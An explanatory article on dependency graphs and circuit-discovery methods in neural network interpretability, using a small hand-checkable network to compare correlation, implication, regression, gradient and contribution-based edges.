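# Dependency graphs as explanations of neural network computation

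## What is a dependency graph of a neural network?

A dependency graph of a neural network is a diagram that researchers draw to explain how the network arrives at its output. Each node stands for a part of the network, which can be a single neuron, a larger component, or a concept that researchers have found in the network's internal numbers. An edge is an arrow from one node to another, and it represents the claim that the second part depends on the first. The meaning of "depends" varies between kinds of graph, and many of the disagreements between graphs come from these different meanings.

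These diagrams are needed because nobody writes down the rules by which a network labels a picture or completes a sentence. A training procedure adjusts a great many numbers until the outputs are right, and people have to work out the rules afterwards, if there are any. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of causal methods in this field, traces the effort back to 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues published the backpropagation training algorithm and examined the weights and activations of their own network by hand. During the 1990s researchers extracted rules and decision trees from small networks, often after removing the less useful parts. As networks grew, there were too many rules to read. Most of today's graphs address this by keeping only the few parts and connections that matter for some behaviour.

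### Neurons, layers and a small network

A neuron (or unit) is a calculation that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the network's input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes its inputs from the activations of the previous layer.

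The fixed function must be nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line, because otherwise a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A network small enough to check by hand will help with everything that follows. Its input x is 0 or 1, equally often. Between input and output it has four hidden units:

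a = x, b = x, c = 1, d = x

and its output is

y = min(1, a + b) + 2c.

Unit c has a weight of 0 on the input and a bias of 1, so its value is always 1. Unit d copies the input, as a and b do, but its weight into the output is 0, so it does not affect y.

The function min(1, s) is not itself a ReLU, but two ReLUs make one:

min(1, s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), for s ≥ 0.

When s is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and the result is s. When s is greater than 1, the second term subtracts the excess, so the result is 1. The identity fails for negative s, but a and b are always 0 or 1 when the network runs normally. Strictly, there are two more ReLU units between the hidden units and the output, but it is simpler to count them as part of the output's calculation.

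| x | a | b | c | d | a + b | min(1, a + b) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When x is 1, either a or b alone would be enough to bring the first term to 1, and half of their sum has no effect.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the recent work on dependency graphs concerns language models, most of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

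The intermediate computation is easiest to follow through the residual stream, a list of numbers kept at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this view, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts it. The list starts as the numbers that represent the token, and each component adds its output to it. The residual stream does no processing itself, so at any depth it is the sum of those initial numbers and the outputs of all earlier components.

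Two kinds of component add to the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer is a layer of neurons with a set of input weights and a set of output weights, and it processes each token position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It calculates a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It then takes a weighted sum of the values, in which a position counts for more the better its key matches the query. The head multiplies this sum by another set of weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An earlier component can affect a head's query, keys or values, so the head has three separate inputs.

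### The graph that every network already has

A neural network is a calculation, and every calculation has a computational graph, which is a complete record of which quantities are computed from which others. In the small network, arrows run from x to a, b and d, and from a, b and c to y. We can also draw an arrow from d to y for the connection with weight 0, but that connection always contributes 0 to y.

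*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines the nodes of a transformer's graph as its attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge specifies where a node's output goes. This graph is very dense because the residual stream gives each component the sum of all earlier outputs as its input, so every node has an edge to every node downstream of it.

The standard example is GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, reports that its graph has 156 nodes and 32,491 edges. The number of edges can be derived from how the components connect, if the input and output are added as nodes. The heads receive 31,320 edges (three from each upstream node, for query, key and value), the MLP layers receive 1,014, and the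 output receives 157.

A finer graph, with one node for each neuron, would be much larger than this coarse one. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in its residual stream at each position, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons, or 3,072. The links from neurons in each MLP layer to neurons in later MLP layers would alone number more than 600 million.

Mueller and colleagues correctly object in their survey that the full computational graph is too large to interpret directly, but it may have a worse defect. If every component connects to every later one, the presence of an edge gives no information. The graph is also the same whether the model is matching a verb to its subject or adding two numbers. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights can do neither, yet it has the same graph as the trained model, because the graph records only the architecture. A graph that shows what the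 model learned has to leave parts out for a reason.

A dependency graph is such a reduced graph. Researchers usually call it a circuit when it is a subgraph of the computational graph and its makers claim that it carries out one particular behaviour. For example, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the end year has to come after the start year. Their automatic search, which works by overwriting activations, kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges.

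### Nodes, edges and scope

Reducing a network to a dependency graph requires choosing what a node is, what an edge represents, and whether the graph covers one input, one class of inputs or one task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats describing the nodes and edges as a separate step before searching for the important ones. This step affects the results more than is apparent from the finished graph.

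A node can be a neuron, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted mixture of many neurons. Neurons and heads are already distinct parts of the network, but finding a direction usually takes an extra tool. Directions are useful because the concepts people can name often do not line up with single neurons. Researchers have not settled on how fine-grained nodes should be. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) works with circuits of single neurons, while graphs of heads and MLP layers remain a common standard of comparison. Several parts can also share one node. If a and b in the small network were merged into a single node holding a + b, the graph could not show which of the two y depends on.

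Token positions raise the same issue, because a head runs at every position in the text and can appear in the graph once or once per position. In the GPT-2 small circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), each node is a head at a particular position. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, also separate the positions. They score each edge once per position and add edges that cross from one position to another, so the graph to be searched grows with the length of the text. They argue that this is worthwhile because an edge may push the output up at one position and down at another, and a total over positions hides both effects. When they ranked the edges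 for indirect object identification with and without this cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the two lists, compared with only 3.9% between lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data.

Edges are harder to define than nodes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, calls them "abstract objects that reflect information flow", which leaves their definition almost entirely open. Even a transformer's basic wiring can be drawn in more than one way. The program that runs a transformer passes a running total from one layer to the next, so a literal drawing would connect only neighbouring layers. Most researchers instead split the total into its parts and draw an edge from each component to all later ones. Conmy and colleagues point out that this decision determines which effects count as direct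 and which count as passing through something else.

The arrows in a dependency graph represent more than the network's wiring, and arrows that look the same can mean different things. An arrow from one unit to another may mean that their activations rise and fall together over many inputs, that a slight change in the first would change the second, that the first supplied a share of the second's value on a particular run (its contribution), or that overwriting the first with a different value changes the second. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses another meaning. It draws an edge between two of GPT-2's 144 heads when a statistical test finds that the later head picks up what the earlier one put into the residual stream. It tested queries, keys and values separately, which gave 28,512 candidate edges, and 1,051 passed.

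What an edge can mean depends on which runs the graph covers. A graph may explain one run, such as a language model's answer to a single prompt. It may also cover a class, such as all the photographs a classifier should label as dogs, or a task with thousands of example sentences. An edge in a single-run graph can't mean that two nodes rise and fall together, because nothing varies in a single run. Graphs for whole tasks average over runs that may have little in common. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects in prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped a good deal within each group but had almost no edges in common between groups. A single graph for subject-verb agreement would then average at least two mechanisms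 and perhaps describe neither well.

### Intervention, patching and ablation

Some kinds of edge are based on observing the network as it runs, and others on intervening in it. An intervention sets one part of the network to a chosen value and lets the rest compute from there. Patching is an intervention that takes this value from a run on another input. Ablation is an intervention that removes a part's information by setting the part to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The terms overlap, and usage varies. In their benchmark paper, Mueller and colleagues use "activation patching" to include zeroing.

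A pair of inputs from Hanna and colleagues shows how a patch works. A language model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and "is" to "are" after "The key on the cabinet". To test one attention head, a researcher runs the model on the sentence with "key" and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the sentence with "keys" but replaces the head's output with the saved one, so all later components calculate with the replacement. If the preference for "are" shrinks, the head was passing on information about whether the noun was singular or plural.

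The size of the change is the causal effect. In the notation of the survey by Mueller and colleagues, with m for the quantity of interest, z for the part under test, z₁ for its normal value and z₂ for the value put in, it is

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. The formula contains z₂, so there is no effect of a part as such, only an effect relative to a replacement. Unit c shows how much hangs on this. Take x = 1, where y is 3. If c becomes 0, y drops to 1 and the effect is 2. If c instead takes its value from the run on x = 0, that value is 1, nothing changes, and the effect is 0. Its average over the inputs is also 1, with the same result.

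Wang and colleagues object to replacing outputs with zero because zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of a network may rely on the average output of an earlier part as a constant, so zeroing it can break something unrelated to the task. They found the results of zeroing noisy and used averages instead, which remove what varies between inputs and keep what is constant. Patching has another advantage, mentioned by Mueller and colleagues in the benchmark paper: a component only ever receives values it could really take. But a patch can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. If one name in Wang and colleagues' sentence is swapped for a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it comes up with the right name at all.

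According to the formula for the small network, y depends on a, b and c. According to the recorded activations, it depends on a, b and d, which all increase when y does, while c stays constant. Setting c to zero has a large effect on y, but patching c between the two inputs has none. Either a or b can substitute for the other, so an experimenter has to decide whether to change them one at a time or together. Each of these answers is correct for one meaning of the arrow, so readers can check a graph only if its makers say which meaning they intended.

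## What can a graph built only from recorded activations show?

The simplest way to draw a dependency graph is to run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and connect the parts whose activations follow some regular pattern. Researchers change nothing inside the network, so the method takes little compute and suits almost any architecture. It also avoids a problem with interventions. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream of it, so a graph of all such links just reproduces the architecture. A researcher could keep only the strong links, but would first have to measure all of them. But the activations of two neurons can follow a regular pattern without either neuron acting on the other, so a graph built from recordings can connect neurons that have no causal link.

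### Correlation between neurons

In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) took their method from neuroscience, where functional graphs represent statistical dependencies in brain activity. Their co-activation graph has one node for each neuron, including the output neurons that represent the classes. To build it, they fed the network a sample of inputs and recorded one activation per neuron per input. For filters, which are common in image classifiers and calculate a value for each region of the picture, they recorded the average over regions.

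They then calculate the Spearman correlation between every pair of neurons. This measure ranks each neuron's activations and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and the activations need not be linearly related. They drop every edge with a weight below 0.3, a threshold they chose by trial to keep only substantial positive correlations without splitting the graph. The edges have no direction and can join neurons in the same layer or in any two layers.

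Horta and colleagues' largest example was MobileNetV2, an image classifier that reached 94.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, which connected about 2% of the possible pairs of nodes. They used a standard algorithm to find communities, which are groups of nodes with unusually strong connections to each other. It put the vehicles in one group and split the animals into two, one with deer, dog and horse and the other with frog, bird and cat. Ten runs gave the same groups. When they adjusted the algorithm to find fewer groups, the two animal groups merged.

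This is good evidence that the network responds similarly to different animals, and the classes that shared many neurons also accounted for most of its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about how the network tells animals apart. Horta and colleagues thought it plausible that neurons for animal parts would fall in the animal communities, but left testing this for later work.

They also tested whether well-connected neurons matter more by removing neurons one at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. When they ordered the neurons by PageRank, a score based on how many neighbours a node has and how important those neighbours are, removing the highest first caused a strong loss in all three networks. Removing the lowest first had little effect until many more neurons were gone. Ordering by degree, the sum of a neuron's edge weights, gave no consistent pattern. High-degree neurons mattered most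 in the CIFAR-10 network, low-degree neurons mattered most in a network for pictures of clothes, and the order made little difference in one for handwritten digits.

Horta and colleagues reply, correctly, that a node with low degree can still have a high PageRank, but the two scores are usually close on an undirected graph. Without its small allowance for random jumps, PageRank can be exactly proportional to degree. A result that holds for one score and reverses for the other is probably fragile, and Horta and colleagues themselves warn that the choice of threshold biases the analysis. Removing a neuron also tests only the node, not whether any particular edge carries an influence.

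The small network from the first section shows how much a unit's correlation with the output can differ from its influence on the output. The hidden units are a = b = d = x and c = 1, and the output is y = min(1, a + b) + 2c.

| Unit | Correlation with y | y at x = 1 if the unit is set to 0 | y at x = 0 if the unit is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 (no change) | 3 |
| b | 1 | 3 (no change) | 3 |
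| c | undefined | 1 | 2 (no change) |
| d | 1 | 3 (no change) | 2 (no change) |

The co-activation graph connects a, b, d and y to one another with edges of weight 1 and leaves c unconnected. Strictly, the correlation between c and anything else is undefined, because the formula divides by the amount of variation, and c doesn't vary. But c supplies 2 of the 3 units of output when x is 1, so an explanation of why the output is 3 and not 1 has to include it.

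Unit d, by contrast, correlates perfectly with y because both depend on x, but d has no effect on y. The graph gives a, b and d identical positions, so no score calculated from the graph can distinguish a and b, which can raise the output, from d, which can't. More data would not help, since the three units take the same value on every input.

### Implication between neurons

Hu and Tian (2022), in *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, used logical implication, which has a direction, unlike correlation. They first reduced each neuron's activation to true or false, so that a node stands for a neuron being active or not active. This requires a cut-off, and the choice can matter a good deal. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025), which also turns neurons into true-or-false statements, searches for the best cut-off for each selected neuron separately.

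An edge from neuron i to neuron j means that when i is active, j is active too, with some exceptions. Only inputs on which i is active and j is inactive count against this implication, so one can check an edge on recorded data by taking the inputs on which i is active and measuring how often j is also active. If j is active on many other inputs as well, the implication does not hold in reverse.

Hu and Tian give the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. In its graph, the activation of neuron 28 implies the activation of neuron 31, and the prediction "even" implies that neuron 26 is not active. The second edge runs from the network's output back to a neuron inside it, opposite to the order of computation. An edge in this kind of graph means that we can infer one fact from another, and the inferred fact may come earlier in the computation.

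An arrow from a neuron to a class means that the neuron is sufficient for the class: if the neuron is active, the network predicts that class. An arrow from a class to a neuron means that the neuron is necessary for the class: if the network predicts that class, the neuron is active.

Implications that Hu and Tian extracted from training data also held with high accuracy on test data. This was true for both image classifiers and transformers, and for images, ordinary text and program code. But high accuracy alone can be misleading. If neuron j is active on 95% of all inputs, an unrelated neuron will appear to imply it about 95% of the time. Unit c in the small network is the extreme case. It is always active, so both "a is active" and "a is not active" imply that c is active.

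Hu and Tian found implications that carried over to new data only in trained networks. Untrained networks, whose weights are random, can also have neurons that are nearly always active, so the difference suggests that most of the implications did not hold merely because a neuron was nearly always active. Hu and Tian also found that trained networks kept such dependencies when the inputs were random. The dependencies therefore cannot come only from the particular pictures or sentences in the dataset, and training must have put them into the weights.

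None of this shows that an edge means one neuron influences another, and Hu and Tian's own results include the clearest demonstration. They found implications between the neurons of two independently trained models, and these also held on new data. Nothing passes from one model to the other, so what their neurons have in common must come from the inputs and the training. *Neural Dependencies Emerging From Learning Massive Categories* (2023) describes a similar case in large image classifiers, where a weighted sum of the output scores for a few categories can reproduce the score for another category, even when that score comes from a different model with a different architecture. Output scores don't normally feed into one another even within one model.

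Suppose a hidden unit in the small network counts as active when it is 1, and y counts as high when it is 3. Then d being active is both sufficient and necessary for a high output, although d has no effect on the output.

### Changing the prediction

Hu and Tian went beyond recordings and tried changing a network's activations so that it would classify a picture as, say, the digit 2. Their method was to "activate necessary neurons of sufficient neurons" of that class. They first found the neurons whose activation implies the prediction 2, then followed the arrows from those neurons to everything their activation implies. They then switched these implied neurons on and let the rest of the network calculate. They report that this made the network predict the class they wanted.

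Going through necessary neurons makes sense because a sufficient neuron may do little when it is active alone. It was labeled sufficient based on ordinary runs, where many other neurons were active too. Switching on everything it implies also activates the neurons that normally accompany it.

We can apply the recipe to the small network, starting from the run on x = 0, where y is 2, and aiming for a high output. Suppose we choose d as the sufficient neuron. Its activation implies that a, b and c are active, so we set all three to 1. The output rises to min(1, 2) + 2 = 3, as intended. If we set only d to 1, the output stays at 2.

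So the recipe can succeed even when it starts from a neuron that has no effect on the output, because the neurons that do affect it are switched on too. A changed prediction proves that the chosen neurons can together control the output, but not that any single edge carries an influence. To test the edge from i to j, an experimenter would have to switch on i alone and see whether j becomes active. In a simple layered network, switching on i cannot activate j if both are in the same layer, however reliably j is active when i is in the recordings. Switching on an equally large set of neurons not chosen from the graph would also help, since forcing many neurons on at once could change a prediction for other reasons.

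Hu and Tian also make the stronger claim that their graph is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Geiger, Lu and colleagues, defines this term to require that the graph and the network respond alike to matching interventions. The edge from d to a high output fails that requirement if we read it as a cause, because it predicts a change that does not happen.

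### Adding the order of the layers

Some of these errors are avoidable because the order of calculation is known. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) draws arrows only from one layer to the next and uses recorded activations to estimate the probability of each value given the values in the previous layer. But the method assumes the arrows rather than inferring them from the activations, and in the paper's example every node has an arrow to every node in the next layer.

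Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also take the direction of their arrows from the architecture, but they let the data decide which arrows to keep. Their method, CircuitLasso, tries to predict each component from all the earlier ones by a weighted sum:

xⱼ ≈ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ

Here xⱼ is the activation of component j, the sum runs over the components i that come before it, and Aᵢⱼ is the coefficient for the edge from i to j. The method chooses the coefficients that minimise

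Σ (xⱼ − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ)² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|,

where the first sum covers all recorded runs and all components j. The second term is a penalty on large coefficients, and its strength is λ. This combination is called the lasso, and it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Each remaining coefficient is an edge. Because the earlier components compete to predict xⱼ, one that only repeats what another already supplies need not get an edge. A graph of pairwise correlations would connect both.

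Yin and colleagues call the equations a surrogate for the network. They aim to find which components depend on which, without measuring how strong each effect is. The usual theorems for inferring causes from such equations assume, among other things, that no relevant variable is missing and that the relationships have the right form. Yin and colleagues do not rely on these theorems, and they say the assumptions hold only approximately in a transformer. Because the same prompt always gives the same activations, the error term contains no random noise, only what a weighted sum fails to capture.

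The attraction of building a graph only from recorded activations is that it can take less compute. CircuitLasso runs the model once per input to collect activations, then solves a regression. Its main competitor, EAP-ig, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which requires a further forward run and a backward pass through the model. The compute needed for CircuitLasso's regression grows roughly with the square of the number of places where activations are recorded, and Yin and colleagues can guarantee an advantage only when the prompts are long enough relative to that number.

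The method was tested on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. The error is the number of edges missing from the recovered graph or wrongly included in it. EAP is an older, simpler version of EAP-ig.

| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per case (17 cases) | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.61 |
| Seconds per case (17 cases) | 16.3 | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| Wrongly included edges per case (16 synthetic cases) | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
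| Missed edges per case (16 synthetic cases) | 1.90 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Average share of true edges found (16 synthetic cases) | 39.8% | 49.1% | 29.9% |

Yin and colleagues claim that CircuitLasso has accuracy comparable to EAP-ig at a third of the running time, and the figures support that. The two methods made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 synthetic cases. But this is a low standard, because the 16 true circuits have only 53 edges in total, so a graph with no edges would average 3.31 errors per case. CircuitLasso averages about 2.35, EAP-ig 2.19 and EAP 3.08. In four of the 16 cases, CircuitLasso found none of the true edges. A version that allows curved relationships made slightly fewer errors over all 17 cases (2.84 on average) but took 3.7 times as long, so it loses the speed advantage that was the reason for using CircuitLasso.

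In the small network, the order of the layers rules out edges between a, b and d and arrows from y back to any of them, but regression still cannot determine their separate effects on y. When we predict y from the four hidden units, the data determine only the sum of the coefficients on a, b and d. With the two inputs as data and a small λ, the best fit has a sum of 1 − λ/2, and any division of that sum into non-negative parts is equally good, including one that gives all of it to d.

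Unit c is missing from the co-activation graph, but here it gets a coefficient of 2, its true weight, because the equation has no separate constant term and c serves as one. If a researcher first subtracts each unit's average, as people often do in regression, c becomes 0 on both inputs and drops out again.

### Concepts that occur together

CircuitLasso's speed matters most when the nodes are features, because there are so many of them. Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small with 32,768 features per layer, which gives over a billion possible edges between each pair of neighbouring layers, far too many to patch one by one. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The inputs were 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not.

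Some paths in the resulting graph are plausible. A feature for words ending in "-self" appears in every layer from 8 to 12, with an edge from each to the next. But there is also an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, as in one of their examples, "He said that himself was hungry." The hunger and thirst feature may be a real model's version of unit d, an earlier part that predicts a later one because both respond to the same text. A reader can spot this spurious edge only because the two concepts have no sensible connection, and could mistake one between related concepts for a real dependency.

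The last edges in this graph lead to the linguists' labels rather than to anything GPT-2 produced, so they show what someone could predict from the features, not how the model uses them. The predictions are also not very good. At the best penalty, the regression was right on 95.70% of the training sentences but only 72.77% of the test sentences. It still scored 69.14% on the test sentences with its coefficients shrunk almost to nothing.

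Yin and colleagues also checked the graph by ablation. When they ablated features in GPT-2 itself, the results were close to those of SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervening on the model. They removed single edges inside the regression and concluded that a few edges govern the prediction. That result describes the regression, and GPT-2 might not behave the same way.

The method is better justified in their last experiment, which used a single layer instead of a multi-layer graph. The task was predicting people's professions from their biographies, using training data in which profession and gender were strongly linked. Yin and colleagues fitted the regression to features from the language model Gemma-2-9B, selected by hand the important features that tracked gender, and set them to zero. On test data without the link, accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 70.8% for an uncorrected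 classifier and 77.1% for SHIFT. The procedure took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Here the regression is itself the classifier being corrected, so a feature's coefficient times its activation is exactly what that feature adds to the score.

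## How are edges calculated from gradients and contributions?

A network's weights are known, so researchers can use them to calculate edges instead of estimating coefficients from recordings, as a regression does. They can calculate a gradient, which is how much the output would change if a unit's activation changed slightly, or a contribution, which is how much of the output the unit supplied. Either measure gives every edge a value, but the two values can be completely different.

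### Sensitivity and contribution

For a unit with activation z and an output y, the two quantities are

sensitivity = ∂y/∂z

contribution = z × ∂y/∂z

Here ∂y/∂z is the gradient, the rate at which y changes when z changes and the other units in z's layer stay fixed. For an edge between two inner units, y is the activation of the later one. The second formula, known as gradient times activation, is the simplest way to calculate a contribution. It is exact when y is a weighted sum, because the gradient is then the unit's weight. Otherwise, it is one of several ways to divide y into contributions.

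*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity scores can be used to answer the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", but not the more basic question of what makes it a car. The paper's scores are squared gradients, which add up to a measure of how steeply the output varies around the image, not to the output itself.

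In the small network, let the two ReLUs inside the first term be p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1), so that y = p − q + 2c. At x = 1, p is 2, q is 1 and y is 3.

| Unit at x = 1 | Activation | Sensitivity of y | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients for a and b are 0 because their sum is 2, and the first term stays constant once that sum exceeds 1. This is called saturation, where a unit has already driven a later part of the network to its limit, so changing the unit slightly has no effect. Unit d also has a gradient of 0, but that is because its weight is 0. So at this input, the gradient of y is no better than correlation for distinguishing a from d.

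At x = 0, a slight increase in a or b would raise y by as much as the increase itself, so their sensitivity is 1. (Most software takes the slope of a ReLU at exactly 0 to be 0, so it would not detect this sensitivity.) But their activations are 0, so their contributions are 0. Gradient times activation therefore gives a and b no credit on either input, although they are the only reason the output differs between the two inputs.

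The contributions at x = 1 add up to 2, but the output is 3. The formula attributes the remaining 1 to the constant in the threshold. When q is active, it equals a + b − 1, so p − q is (a + b) − (a + b − 1), in which a and b cancel and leave 1. This attribution is arithmetically correct but explains the output poorly, since the constant would have supplied nothing if a and b had both been 0.

One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a starting point to the actual activations. If we raise all four hidden units together from 0 to 1, the gradient for a is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Units a and b get 1/2 each, c gets 2, d gets 0, and the total is 3. If we start from the run on x = 0 instead, c does not change along the path, so it gets 0, and the total is 1, the difference between the two outputs. The credit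 depends on the starting point, much as a causal effect depends on the replacement value. Saturation also affects the gradient estimates of patching described in the next section.

### Following gradients from layer to layer

Dimanov and Jamnik's step-wise sensitivity analysis (2018) builds graphs from sensitivities. Dimanov developed the approach under the name DGINN in his Cambridge thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2020). A patent application, *Method for Inspecting a Neural Network* (2021), almost certainly describes the same method. It also performs a sensitivity analysis between one layer and the next, and although it does not use the name DGINN, it contains the phrase "dependency graphs for interpreting neural networks", which has the same initials.

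The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect images that the network has assigned to one class, such as hammerhead sharks, and choose the output neuron for that class.
2. For each image, calculate the gradient of that neuron with respect to every neuron in the layer below.
3. Keep only the outliers. The usual rule takes the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, and keeps values more than 1.5 times that distance beyond either quartile. For simplicity, the inventors may keep only the positive outliers.
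4. Repeat from the neurons just kept, one layer at a time, down to the input.
5. Count how often each neuron was an outlier across the images, and join the most frequent ones into a graph for the class.

An edge in the finished graph means that the upper neuron was unusually sensitive to the lower one on many images of the class. The method also allows other measures in step 2, including integrated gradients and occlusion, which involves hiding part of the input and observing the change. Using one of these measures would change what the edges mean, even though the graph would look the same.

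The step-wise method, which works layer by layer, has an advantage when units saturate. At x = 1 in the small network, the gradient of y is 1 with respect to p and −1 with respect to q, and both p and q have a gradient of 1 with respect to a. The gradient of y with respect to a sums the two paths, so it is 1 − 1 = 0. The step-wise method doesn't sum the paths, so a and b can keep their edges to p and q, while d has none. The outlier rule could still remove the edges from a and b.

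That rule assumes, as its inventors acknowledge, that only the outliers are relevant. They found that the relevance values within a layer were roughly normally distributed, apart from a few outliers. But even a perfectly normal distribution has about 0.35% of its values above the upper limit, or 14 neurons out of 4,096, so the rule would select neurons as "relevant" even in a layer where none stood out. Counting over many images protects against a fluke on one image, but a neuron with a large weight can still recur because of that weight, whatever the class.

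In their example with 100 hammerhead images, the inventors found 189 different positive outliers, or 4.6% of 4,096 neurons. Three of them appeared for almost every image and most of the others only occasionally. The inventors suggest that the frequent ones drive the classification and the others add nuance. They also point out that a method that picked the largest weights would choose the same neurons every time. Their method may differ little from this one, though, because the gradient of an active ReLU neuron with respect to a neuron directly below it is the weight between them.

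The inventors then compared four shark images, found that relevance peaked at the same neurons in all four, and inferred that these neurons encode features specific to hammerhead sharks. This is doubtful, because the graph for Egyptian cats shared six of its eight most relevant neurons with the shark graph, and in both graphs several edges led into neuron 155. The inventors say that anyone who saw only one of the graphs would have wrongly concluded that this neuron encodes a shark or a cat.

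They conclude that the shared neuron must encode something more abstract. That is possible, since both classes are animals, but the neuron could also strongly affect later layers whatever the picture shows, as unit c does in the small network. A graph for a class that isn't an animal, such as buses or teapots, would help decide between these explanations.

The inventors also confuse sensitivity with contribution. They define the most relevant neurons as those that need the least change to have the most effect on the layer above, which describes sensitivity. They then say that a neuron with a large positive value contributes substantially to that layer. The two quantities can differ, since unit a has a sensitivity of 1 at x = 0 but contributes nothing.

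According to the abstract of *Interpretable Deep Learning*, DGINN and a second framework, CME, can "extract specific class representations from 5% of the network parameters". This 5% is a share of the weights and biases, whereas the 4.6% in the shark example is a share of the neurons, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For example, if we kept 5% of the neurons in each of two fully connected layers, we would keep only 0.25% of the weights between them. The other 95% of the parameters may also still play a part in recognising the class.

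The application proposes other uses, such as finding images that may be misclassified because their graphs differ from those of the rest of their class, or comparing graphs for training and test data to detect changes in the data. The granted patent, *Method for inspecting a neural network* (2022), has the same description but limits its main claim to image classification.

### Passing credit backward through a transformer

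Contributions are harder to calculate in a transformer, because attention heads and MLP layers are both nonlinear. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, deal with this by writing both in the same form,

output = φ(S) U,

where U is a list of values and φ(S) determines how much of each value to use. In an attention head, S holds the matches between the query and the keys, φ turns them into attention weights, and U holds the values at the various token positions. In an MLP layer, S holds the weighted sums that go into the neurons, φ is the neurons' nonlinear function, and U holds their output weights.

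The UNPACK method runs the model once and holds φ(S) fixed at its values from that run. Each output is then a weighted sum, as is the residual stream, so the method can calculate how much each term contributed. UNPACK needs no gradients, interventions or extra training.

UNPACK starts at the logit of the predicted token. Each component's credit is the amount its output adds directly to this logit, measured against the average over the vocabulary. UNPACK divides this credit among the component's entries, which are token positions for a head and neurons for an MLP layer, according to how much each entry supplied. It then passes each entry's credit to the earlier components that produced that entry, and repeats the process until all credit has reached the input tokens.

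An MLP neuron has only one kind of input, so its credit goes to the components that contributed to its weighted sum. An attention head has three kinds (queries, keys and values), so UNPACK splits the credit at each token position into thirds. One third goes to the components that built the query, one to those that built the matching key, and one to those that built the value the head read at that position. The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the run shows that the components that directed the head's attention contributed as much as those that supplied what it read.

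UNPACK divides a head's credit among positions according to what each one adds to the output, rather than by attention weight alone. Many heads direct much of their attention to the first token in the text, whose value adds almost nothing to the output. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight on 50 indirect-object prompts, the first position received the most credit 32% of the time. It never did when they divided credit by what each position added to the output.

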